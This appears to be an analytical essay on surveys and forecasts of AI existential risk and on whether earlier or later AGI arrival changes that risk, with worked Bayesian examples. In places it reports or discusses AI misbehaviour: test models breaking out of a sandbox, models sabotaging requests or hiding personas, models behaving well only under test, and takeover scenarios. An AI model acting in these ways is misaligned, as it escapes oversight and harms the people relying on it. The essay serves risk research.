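The institute then asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. These are the median answers.

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
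| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100 percent because each is a separate median, and the middle answer to one question may come from a different person than the middle answer to another.)

The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance of such an outcome within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concluded from this that even some sceptics think there is a real chance of a catastrophe in that period. A natural reading is that the groups agree about how dangerous AI is and disagree only about when the harm will come.

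That conclusion is too strong, because the institute added milder disasters and extended the period to a thousand years at the same time. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. Adding milder disasters reduced the ratio to less than 5, and extending the period reduced it to 1.3, so most of the convergence in the ratio came from adding milder disasters. The difference between the estimates, however, grew from 20 to 27 percentage points with milder disasters included and shrank to 10 only with the longer period, so the longer period produced all of the convergence in the difference.

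The groups also had different disasters in mind. The sceptics gave a 4 percent chance that people would misuse AI and cause a large fall in well-being before 2100, while the concerned group gave 2 percent. But the sceptics gave only a 0.02 percent chance that an AI would deliberately exterminate humanity by then, while the concerned group gave 12 percent. A sceptic and a concerned participant who both gave a 30 percent chance of disaster in the next thousand years could therefore still disagree about whether misaligned AI would try to kill everyone.

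### How participants thought early progress would affect the risk

Some of the study's questions bore more directly on whether faster progress means more danger. In one, participants said how their estimates of the risk by 2100 would change if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a year before 2070. Ten said the risk would be higher, eight said it would be lower and four said it would make no difference. The eight included six of the eleven participants in the concerned group. Some participants reasoned that such growth would show that people could control very capable AI, while others thought that AI useful enough to cause it would soon be dangerous.

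Another question was what participants would think if, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. One concerned participant started from a risk of 35 percent and added ten points "for shorter timelines". Another expected governments to respond better after such a finding, but also expected AGI sooner, and did not know which effect would be larger. Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, this one was the most likely to bring the groups closer together. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Questions about the near-term economic effects of AI and about many of its abilities would close even less of it. Most of the disagreement about danger would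 therefore remain even after participants had seen how fast AI had progressed by 2030.

The study was small, and the institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so their answers do not show how beliefs about dates and danger are related among experts in general. Larger surveys are better for that, though they gather less detail from each person.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in a very similar survey a year earlier.

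They also asked how good or bad this would be for humanity in the long run, and told respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point. The answers are therefore estimates of risk conditional on that assumption.

The median estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent in both years, although the expected date had moved 13 years closer. The mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who put the chance at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. If researchers thought an early arrival was much more dangerous, and nothing else had changed, these figures should have risen.

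However, ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out between the two surveys, and governments began to take an interest in AI safety. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to the risk after GPT-4. The same events could have made AI seem both nearer and somewhat less dangerous, and the two effects might have cancelled out in the median. The later survey also covered six publications instead of two, though Grace and colleagues found that this had little effect on predictions of when AI would reach various milestones.

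The median is also too coarse to detect a small effect, because many people answer these questions with round numbers such as 1, 5 or 10 percent. Suppose every researcher thought an arrival 13 years earlier would raise the risk by a tenth. Someone who had said 5 percent should then say 5.5 percent, but would probably say 5 again. The surveys are good evidence that researchers did not raise their estimates of the danger dramatically when they began to expect advanced AI sooner, but the results can't rule out a modest link.

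Small changes in wording had larger effects than the 13 years did. Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5 percent. When they asked another group for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, the median was 10 percent. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because any catastrophe caused by failing to control AI is also caused by AI advances. Wording also affected the dates, as the year with a 50 percent chance moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks.

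Adding a deadline to the question about extinction made little difference. Another group, which gave the chance of the same catastrophe within the next 100 years, had the same median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the group with no deadline. Either most researchers who expect a catastrophe expect it within a century, or many paid little attention to the deadline. Either way, the deadline makes the answers only slightly more useful for distinguishing the risk by a given date from the risk over all time.

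Researchers also disagreed about whether slower progress would help. When asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose slower than the current speed, 38 percent chose faster and 27 percent chose no change. These answers give no sign of a consensus that later is better. They may reflect more than views on danger, though, since someone might want faster progress for new medicines while thinking it slightly riskier.

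The forecast dates have proved inaccurate. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to take another 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but it took three. Their estimates of danger could be just as far off, in either direction, though events have not tested those in the same way.

In other surveys, respondents estimate danger without being told to assume that AGI exists. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts judged 18 of 24 risks from AI to have more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations took no further precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. Because these estimates only cover the period to 2030, and mostly concern disasters that humanity would survive, they cannot be compared with the 5 percent in the survey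 by Grace and colleagues. An expert could give high figures in the MIT survey and still think that AGI is decades away and will probably be safe.

### What divides the experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out which beliefs experts tend to hold together. He asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, and defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. About 42 percent agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", and only 27 percent agreed that existing methods of machine learning could produce it.

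Field found that the experts' answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off an AI that misbehaved, and that others had overstated the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

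Agreement with the statement that AGI was too far away to worry about was highly correlated with other beliefs. But the statements with the strongest correlations were all about what AI would be like and how dangerous it would be, and none mentioned a date. The statement about distance is also an imperfect measure of when people expect AGI, because it combines a date with a judgement about what deserves attention. Someone who thinks AGI is 40 years away could agree or disagree with it, and people who think AI is harmless have an extra reason to agree.

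But 77 percent of the experts said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 77 and 42 add up to 119, at least 19 percent agreed with both statements, if everyone answered both. These people presumably think that some catastrophic risks come from AI short of AGI, or that researchers should prepare for dangers that other people can ignore for now. Either way, they did not dismiss the subject because the danger was far off in time.

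The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the arguments for danger. Only 21 percent of all the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek such things as resources and self-preservation. This could mean that people worry once they understand the arguments, or that people who are already worried read more about them. Field's sample can't show which is true. Only about one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship programme.

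### Estimates of risk by arrival date

None of these studies included a direct question about how the danger depends on when AGI arrives. In September 2022, Eli Lifland posted a set of questions in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022) to fill this gap. He divided the future into five periods and asked for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived in each one. The answers are estimates of r(t), the conditional risk for each arrival date.

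Lifland put the overall risk at about 50 percent and divided the other half among three ways things might go well. He gave a 10 percent chance that alignment would turn out to be fairly easy, in which case the date would hardly matter. He gave 20 percent to researchers solving it through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems. He thought extra time would help most in this case, partly because the AI safety field could grow. The last 20 percent was for technical work with strong help from governments and cooperation between developers. He thought later arrival would probably make this slightly more likely, since there would be more warnings first, but he was unsure because developers who cared nothing about alignment might be in the lead by then.

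Kokotajlo then announced in the thread that the question had been added to Metaculus, and he may have arranged this himself. In November 2025, Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) listed separate risks for almost the same periods. The site did not label these figures, but they are presumably its forecasters' combined estimates.

| AGI arrives | Lifland: chance of arrival | Lifland: risk | Metaculus: risk |
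|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 50% |
| 2025 to 2029 | 8% | 60% | 50% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 28% | 55% | 28% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 25% | 50% | 16% |
| 2060 or later | 38% | 45% | 15% |

Both sets of risk estimates fall as the arrival date gets later, but by very different amounts. In Lifland's estimates, AGI arriving after 2060 is three quarters as dangerous as AGI arriving in the late 2020s. In the Metaculus figures, it is less than a third as dangerous, and most of the drop comes between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Lifland said that timing mattered "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

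If the world reaches 2030 without AGI, Lifland's overall risk would fall from 50.5 to 49.5 percent. We calculate this by removing the first two periods and dividing the remaining risk by 91 percent, the chance he gave to the other three. If we combine the Metaculus risks with Lifland's chances of arrival, the overall risk would fall from 22.0 to 19.3 percent. This assumes that the last Metaculus figure also holds after 2099, where its question stops.

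These changes are small mainly because Lifland already thought in 2022 that AGI was unlikely to arrive before 2030. Someone who expected it sooner would change their estimate more if it had not arrived by then. For example, a hypothetical person might give a 40 percent chance of arrival before 2030, 35 percent in the 2030s, 15 percent between 2040 and 2059, and 10 percent later. With Lifland's risks, reaching 2030 without AGI would lower this person's risk estimate from 55 to 52 percent. With the Metaculus risks, it would fall from 34 to 23 percent, a drop of about a third. How much a late arrival should reassure people therefore depends on how steeply they think the risk falls and how much the delay would surprise them.

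There are good reasons not to put much weight on the exact figures. Lifland called his own estimates very rough and did not define AGI in the post. Metaculus forecasters normally improve their scores by being right, but they could not be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. Metaculus also produced a far lower number for a related question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* In October 2024, the median answer from 70 forecasters was 1 percent, while the mean was 13.2 percent, so a few people must have given very high figures. Extinction within five years is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe, which explains some of the difference, but probably not a gap between 1 percent and 28 or 50 percent unless the forecasters expected most catastrophes to be slow or to leave survivors. When the group of forecasters is small and changing, results can also vary widely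 depending on who answers which question.

### Assuming a date and assuming its reason

One reader who answered the questions in Lifland's thread expected AGI much sooner than Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano did at the time, and had often said, "If Ajeya and Paul are right about timelines, we're probably OK." The reader was surprised that their own estimates of the risk from late-arriving AGI were higher than this remark would suggest.

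The reader explained that assuming AGI arrives in 2042 is different from assuming that Cotra was right. If Cotra was right, AGI arrives late because it is hard to build, and progress towards it is fairly gradual. But someone who thinks AGI is easy to build must also consider stranger reasons for a late date. In the reader's example, a frightening accident in 2025 leads governments to impose a ban that keeps AI from being developed for 15 years, until North Korea builds AGI. By then computing power is cheap and plentiful, so takeoff is faster, and the reader thought the danger would probably be greater than in the future Cotra expected.

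Forecasters who answer a question about a late arrival therefore have to average over the reasons for it:

**Risk if AGI arrives in year t = the sum, over all possible reasons for that date, of (chance that this is the reason, given the date) × (risk if this is the reason)**

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk is 20 percent if AGI arrives in the 2040s because it was hard to build, and 60 percent if it arrives then because a ban collapsed. They also agree that if AGI is hard to build, it has a 40 percent chance of arriving in the 2040s. If it is easy to build, they expect it much earlier unless there is a ban, and they see a 10 percent chance of a ban that lasts until the 2040s.

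The two forecasters disagree only about how hard AGI is. The first gives an 80 percent chance that it is easy. She therefore gives an 8 percent chance that AGI is easy and arrives in the 2040s after a ban (10 percent of 80), and an 8 percent chance that it is hard and arrives in the 2040s (40 percent of 20). If she learns that AGI arrived in the 2040s, she will think the two explanations equally likely and put the risk at 40 percent. The second forecaster gives only a 20 percent chance that AGI is easy. His two figures are 2 and 32 percent, so if he learns the same thing, he will put the risk at about 22 percent.

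So the two forecasters give very different estimates of the danger from AGI that arrives in the 2040s, although they agree about how dangerous it would be in every situation they consider. Their views about when AGI will arrive have affected their answers to a question that already specifies when it arrives. This could explain part of the difference between Lifland's 50 percent and the 16 percent on Metaculus for AGI that arrives between 2040 and 2059, but so could other disagreements about the danger.

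The usual reasons for a late date are more ordinary than a ban. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* describes a later arrival in which the current paradigm reached its limits and a brief slump followed, or progress continued more slowly. Anyone who gives a low risk for the 2040s is probably imagining a future like this, in which institutions have had time to adapt.

A government considering a ban would need to know the risk from AGI that arrives late because of the ban, which might be higher or lower than the average for that decade. North Korea's sudden restart is close to the worst case, and a ban that governments lifted together after progress on alignment would be much safer. The risk would also depend on what the ban covered, since people could keep adapting to existing AI if governments restricted only the training of new models.

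Now that the heads of several leading companies have called for a slowdown, deliberate delay is also a more plausible reason for AGI to arrive late than it was when Lifland posted his questions. The reader who raised the problem was fairly confident that the risk would be very high if AGI arrived soon, but very unsure about the risk if it arrived later. That seems reasonable, because arrival in the 2040s could have many more causes than arrival in the next year or two.

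## What a missed date or an early arrival shows about danger

When people who warn of an AI catastrophe predict AGI by a certain year and it does not arrive, critics often conclude that AGI would not be dangerous, or is at least less likely to be. The argument needs another premise to connect when AGI arrives to whether it is dangerous.

### The missing premise

The claim that advanced AI is dangerous does not entail any date, so a missed date does not refute it. If 2027 ends without a catastrophe, that refutes only a combined prediction such as "AI will destroy us by 2027".

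A more plausible premise is that both claims rest on the same evidence. Suppose a doctor infers from a single scan that a patient has a tumour and that it will double in size within a month. If it doesn't double, the doctor has some reason to doubt the scan, and so to doubt that there is a tumour.

Only some arguments about AI are like this. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* bases its forecasts on three kinds of data: the length of the coding tasks that models can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and how much money AI companies earn. None of these shows whether a system would seek power. Carlsmith's case for danger rests mainly on the usefulness of planning and on training methods that select systems by their results, and those reasons would be no stronger or weaker if AI companies' revenue stopped growing. But someone who believes that intelligence comes from one simple procedure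 that nobody has found yet might expect AI to arrive soon, because a single discovery would be enough, and then to leave people behind within weeks. Years of slow, piecemeal progress would be evidence against such a procedure and would weaken both conclusions. Even then, the claim that AI is dangerous would lose only the support it got from that belief, and there might be other reasons to accept it.

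The remaining possibility is that a third factor affects both the date and the danger, as air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather. The method used to build AGI could be such a factor. A missed date would then change our view of the danger by changing our view of the method.

A missed date can also be a reason to trust a forecaster less, but someone who judges dates poorly may still judge danger well.

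### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that current methods are enough to reach AGI and a 40 percent chance that it needs a new one. She thinks AGI has a 70 percent chance of arriving by a certain year, X, if current methods are enough, and a 10 percent chance if they are not. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent for AGI built with current methods and 30 percent for AGI built with a new one. Her conditional risk is therefore 18 percent, which is 60 percent of 10 plus 40 percent of 30. (All these numbers are invented.)

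Year X then ends without AGI. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives more weight to the possibilities that made the evidence more likely:

**Chance that AGI needs a new method, given no arrival by X = (0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 ÷ 0.54 = 2/3**

The missed date has convinced her that AGI probably needs a new method. Since she thinks a new method would be more dangerous, her conditional risk rises from 18 to 23.3 percent. If she had instead learned only that AGI had arrived by X, she would have been 91 percent sure that current methods produced it, and her estimate would have fallen to 11.7 percent.

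A second forecaster agrees with her about the dates but thinks current methods are the dangerous ones, so he swaps her two risk estimates. A third thinks the risk is 20 percent with either method.

| | Before X | No arrival by X | Arrival by X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that current methods are enough | 60% | 33.3% | 91.3% |
| Chance that AGI needs a new method | 40% | 66.7% | 8.7% |
| Conditional risk if the new method is more dangerous | 18% | 23.3% | 11.7% |
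| Conditional risk if current methods are more dangerous | 22% | 16.7% | 28.3% |
| Conditional risk if both are equally dangerous | 20% | 20% | 20% |

All three forecasters see the same date pass and reason correctly, but the first becomes more worried, the second less worried, and the third doesn't change his mind. So whether a missed date makes AI look safer or more dangerous depends on how a person already thought the method affected the danger. Byrnes is closest to the first forecaster because he fears the method that comes after language models, and LeCun is closest to the second because he would trust a new design more.

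If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, her two possible revisions, weighted by how likely each is, must also average to her original estimate. The first forecaster gives AGI a 46 percent chance of arriving by X, and 46 percent of 11.7 plus 54 percent of 23.3 is 18, her original estimate. So a critic who says that a missed date makes AI look safer must accept that AGI arriving on time would have made it look more dangerous.

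The size of the revision depends on how surprising the miss is. If the first forecaster had given AGI only a 20 percent chance of arriving by X with current methods, the missed date would have raised her estimate from 18 to just 18.6 percent. The reason for the miss matters too. If governments had banned further development before X, AGI would have been equally unlikely to arrive with either method, so she could not have learned from its absence which one it needs.

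The example leaves out preparation, which could cancel the whole effect. If safety research after year X halved both risks, to 5 percent for current methods and 15 percent for a new one, the first forecaster's estimate after a missed date would be 11.7 percent, the same as after an arrival. She would still think that AGI probably needed the more dangerous method, but people would have had more time to make it safe.

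### What critics inferred from GPT-5

The best-known early forecast at the time of the 2025 dispute was *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published that April. In it, AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, 2027 was more than sixteen months away. So the critics were responding to signs that the forecast might be too early, which are weaker evidence than a missed date.

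David Sacks disputed the "Doomer narratives" in a post of 9 August, as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). The full text, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), was about more than dates. He said the warnings assumed a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a superintelligence. He saw the opposite happening, with the leading models scoring similarly, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and models developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics. He added that "this could change".

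Sacks was therefore using takeoff speed as the connecting premise. If the danger comes from one model getting far ahead of the others, evidence that no model can do this is evidence against the danger. This is a reasonable argument against some warnings, including the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where a single AI called Sable takes over the world.

However, the similar scores were weak evidence about takeoff. In *AI 2027*, rapid improvement begins only after AI has fully automated coding, which no model could do in August 2025. Both Sacks and Kokotajlo could therefore have expected the leading models to have similar scores. Sacks wrote that companies should not be able to keep overtaking one another if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff. That is a good reason to think that none had done so yet, but it is little help in predicting what would happen once AI could do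 most of the research.

Other warnings do not depend on a single model becoming dominant. Carlsmith's premise about damage concerns all deployed systems together, and one careless company among many could release the system that causes the harm. Sacks welcomed the competition because he most feared an alliance of corporate and state power, which is harder to form when several strong companies compete. He may be right, but competition also gives each company less time for testing, so it could lower the risk of tyranny while raising the risk from misaligned AI.

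Sacks also observed that the models of 2025 were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily and check their output. This bears on danger more directly than anything else in the post, because it is about how the systems behave rather than how soon better ones will arrive. By July 2026, OpenAI's test models had broken out of a sandbox and into another company's systems. That doesn't prove they had objectives of their own, but it makes it harder to describe such models as tools that need a person to direct every step.

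GPT-5 was less dramatic evidence about dates than either side suggested. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, in which case models might have completed eight-hour software tasks half the time on METR's tests by August. That did not happen, and he saw no very large jumps. But the length of task that models could complete had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer term, so progress was about 50 percent faster than its historical rate. The year ruled out some of the earliest dates but did not show that AI had stalled.

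Marginal Revolution went further than Sacks and concluded that GPT-5 counted against extreme scenarios in general, "whether destructive or utopian". This inference works if the third fact is how powerful AI will become. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, it will neither cure every disease nor destroy humanity, so a single release could slightly lower the estimated chance of both outcomes. But someone already sure that companies would eventually build a superintelligence would have no reason to change their estimate of what it would do.

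### How people who warn of catastrophe replied

The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it, and MIT Technology Review published a selection of the interviews in December 2025. Most interviewees said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. According to Obsolete, they still believed AGI was possible and incredibly dangerous, and regarded the disappointment over GPT-5 as a distraction.

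The interviewees did change their minds about the date, which was what the evidence was about, so critics could not fairly say they refused to learn from it. Whether they should also have changed their minds about the danger depends on how they think it is linked to the date. Russell said the case for danger "isn't about imminence", so he need not revise his view. Ladish was relieved to have more time, which implies that he should think the danger at least slightly smaller.

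Lovely found their mood almost contradictory, because they were glad that AGI looked further off but frustrated that people in power were moving policy against them. The two reactions are consistent if a later arrival helps only when people use the extra time. Kokotajlo told Lovely that AI policy seemed to be getting worse, and called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". If officials wrongly take a later date as proof that there was never any danger, they will prepare less, and the extra years will improve safety less than they could have.

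### Later dates, then earlier ones

In January 2026 several newspapers presented a later forecast for superintelligence as a later date for the destruction of humanity. The forecast came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his colleagues. The Guardian's headline, which AI Futures Project quoted in a reply, was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described Kokotajlo as rethinking "the timeline for humanity's end", but also reported that the new forecast put superintelligence at around 2034 and did not try to predict whether or when AI might destroy humanity.

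They also exaggerated the delay. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explained that some of them had compared the most likely year in an old forecast with the median (the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50 percent) in a new one. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent later. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029. A reporter who compared the two would announce a two-year delay even though her forecast had not changed.

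In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. By their own forecast, the scenario was more likely than not to be too early. As in the worked example, a miss that a forecaster had thought likely should change their other beliefs very little.

eWeek also quoted a better reason why slow progress might be reassuring. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, said that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into military and government structures that have developed over decades. If institutions resist AI this strongly, AI will change the world later, and a misaligned system may also find it harder to take power. Slow adoption would then be evidence of lower danger. But the forecast had changed because Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected AI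 to take longer to automate coding, and that is a poor measure of how well an army or a ministry would resist a takeover.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with events and found that progress on its numerical measures was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. They calculated that at the 65 percent pace, the takeoff they had described for 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount.

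The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. They define this as a system so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given such a system a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Now they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and their estimates of the chance that AI could automate all office work before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent.

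METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. They then extended the trend in several ways. A straight-line projection of how good AI is at choosing research directions gave the second half of 2027. A projection based on how much Anthropic's staff said AI sped up their work gave mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

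All of this evidence was about what AI can do and how fast it is improving, not what the models were trying to do. The changes in forecasts alone therefore could not show that AI had become safer in January or more dangerous again in November.

### Why fast progress does not prove danger

An AI that can do all the work of a research laboratory might be aligned or misaligned, and finding out that it will exist in 2027 instead of 2030 doesn't tell us which. People who took the slowdown of 2025 as proof that AI was safe were therefore mistaken, as are those who take the acceleration of 2026 as proof that it is deadly.

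Lifland and colleagues rely on more than speed. They separately claim that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the method for training such a system. Whether a company is "on track" depends partly on the date, because the safety work has to be finished before the system arrives. If the work needs five more years, a company is on track for arrival in 2032 but not in 2027. Their forecast therefore supports the claim about alignment only when combined with an estimate of how much work remains.

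Mowshowitz distinguishes the date a system arrives from the dates when it affects the physical world, when people's decisions can no longer change the outcome, when a takeover becomes visible, and when everyone dies. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thought humanity was unlikely to lose control of its future that year, but he considered it a realistic possibility. The two estimates differ because of his views on what such a system would do, how quickly it would act, and whether people could stop it.

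He also worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default outcome. He argued that a good plan neither assumes more time than that nor fails if the decisive events come later. Someone who thought everything depended on the date might use up all their money and goodwill on one campaign in 2027 and have nothing left for 2030.

Fast progress can still be a good reason to worry more, because it leaves less time to prepare and is some evidence that takeoff will be fast. How much it should raise the conditional risk depends on how strong a person thinks these links are, and Lifland's estimates implied much weaker links than the Metaculus estimates did. Fast progress may even lower the estimate for someone who, like the first forecaster in the worked example, fears a new method more than the current one.

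The risk from AI by a fixed date depends more on timing, because it rises with the chance that AI arrives by then. Someone who starts to expect AI to arrive earlier therefore has good reason to feel more alarmed and to act sooner, even if they don't think AI itself is any more dangerous than they did before.

Anyone who concluded in 2025 that slow progress after GPT-5 made catastrophe less likely should also accept that the acceleration of 2026 made it more likely again. In September 2026, Sacks told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, CBS News, 2026). He said this before METR's findings appeared. His remark is consistent with his earlier post if his confidence came from the balance between rival companies, but it would be harder to defend if his confidence came from the slow pace of progress. Similarly, people who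 said in 2025 that their case never depended on AI arriving soon cannot now treat an early date as confirming it.

### Whether anyone can test the danger claim

If a missed date does not refute the danger claim, critics can fairly ask what would. Internet of Bugs' *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* argues that no experiment or evidence would affect the predictions, because when a date turns out to be wrong, proponents "just move the timeline and insist that they're still correct".

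This objection is serious because a claim that fits every possible observation gives no information about the world. A date makes the claim easy to test. Without one, the claim is about a machine that nobody has built, and even if it is false, its supporters can always reply that the machine has not arrived yet. The disaster that would prove the claim true may also leave nobody alive to confirm it.

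The objection is wrong about the dates themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their predictions against events and published the result, which was that events were moving at about two thirds of the predicted pace. Their group then moved its dates earlier in response to new evidence and admitted that its model had been wrong. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed scenario offers specific hypotheses even if any one of them is unlikely. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made Anthropic's prediction easier to check by spelling out what "powerful AI" would have to do. Its author put the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6 percent and wished that Anthropic had also predicted what would happen along the way.

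But these checks answer only half of the objection, because a forecaster could get every date right and still be completely wrong about the danger. To test a conditional claim, researchers need a stated level of ability more than they need a date. Internet of Bugs is right that people often leave this level unclear. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes superintelligence both as better than every human at almost every mental task and as smarter than humanity collectively. The essay points out that these are different. A computer can beat every human at chess, but it took humanity collectively to work out how to build one that could. If an AI reached the lower level and did no harm, people could disagree about whether it had refuted the book.

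Once the level is clear, researchers can look for a trend. Toxicologists can learn that a drug is poisonous without giving anyone a lethal dose, by giving animals a range of smaller doses and measuring how the harm changes. AI researchers can test a series of increasingly capable models and measure how often each one seeks power or deceives its users without being told to. If this happened more often as models became more capable, despite serious attempts to prevent it, that would support the danger claim. It would count against the claim if the behaviour became rarer and stayed rare in situations very unlike the training. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour, which is slight evidence against the claim that current methods can't instil good behaviour. Lindsey's report that such training often works only in narrow contexts supports that claim.

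Some steps of the argument can be tested on their own. MIRI holds that a system able to solve problems over a long time must already behave as if it has goals. A model that could run a difficult project for a year and still let people redirect it or switch it off at any point would be evidence against this view. If models resisted correction more as their projects became longer, that would support it.

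Another test would measure how well developers can check a model's aims. One team could secretly train a model to pursue a harmful goal, and a second team could try to find that goal. Carlsmith's premise about alignment would become less likely if the second team nearly always succeeded, even with the most capable models, and more likely if it repeatedly failed. If AI took over most AI research and the leading company's lead still did not grow, Sacks would have much better evidence against a runaway model than he had in August 2025.

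People should agree on what would count as evidence for or against danger before they see the result. Otherwise someone who believes AI is dangerous can call a well-behaved model a clever deceiver, and a sceptic can call a badly behaved one a programming error. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), an article in The Atlantic from the same month as Sacks's post, describes models that sabotaged users' requests or seemed to have hidden evil personas, and an episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". People who fear catastrophe could see these as early signs of a technology out of control, while others could see them as faults in an immature product. The behaviour would be more informative if both sides had said beforehand how often they expected it and whether better models would show more of it.

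Stuart Russell argued in the same article that companies that cannot prove relatively weak systems safe cannot expect far more powerful ones to be safe. Failure to prove a system safe is a good reason to doubt a company's assurances, but it does not show that the system is dangerous. Success with weak systems would not prove that stronger ones are safe either, because a model that recognised a test might behave well only until the test ended, as Ofria's simulated organisms did.

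Some parts of the danger claim will remain untestable until much more capable systems exist. A weak model that behaves well may do so because it could not gain anything by rebelling. Researchers cannot safely give a system a real chance to take over just to see what it would do. They can stage a fake one, but a superintelligence might see through it. No one can measure in advance how well humanity would resist a system more capable than all its defenders. Even after superintelligence exists, years of good behaviour would be stronger evidence about that system than about the next one, which might come from a different company and have different goals.

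The claim is still meaningful. Nobody has tested whether a large nuclear war would cause a worldwide famine, so scientists estimate the effect from climate models and the smoke of smaller fires. Their estimates are less certain than a direct test would be. The same is true of estimates of how dangerous a superintelligence would be, including a sceptic's confident claim that it would be harmless, because nobody has been able to test one.

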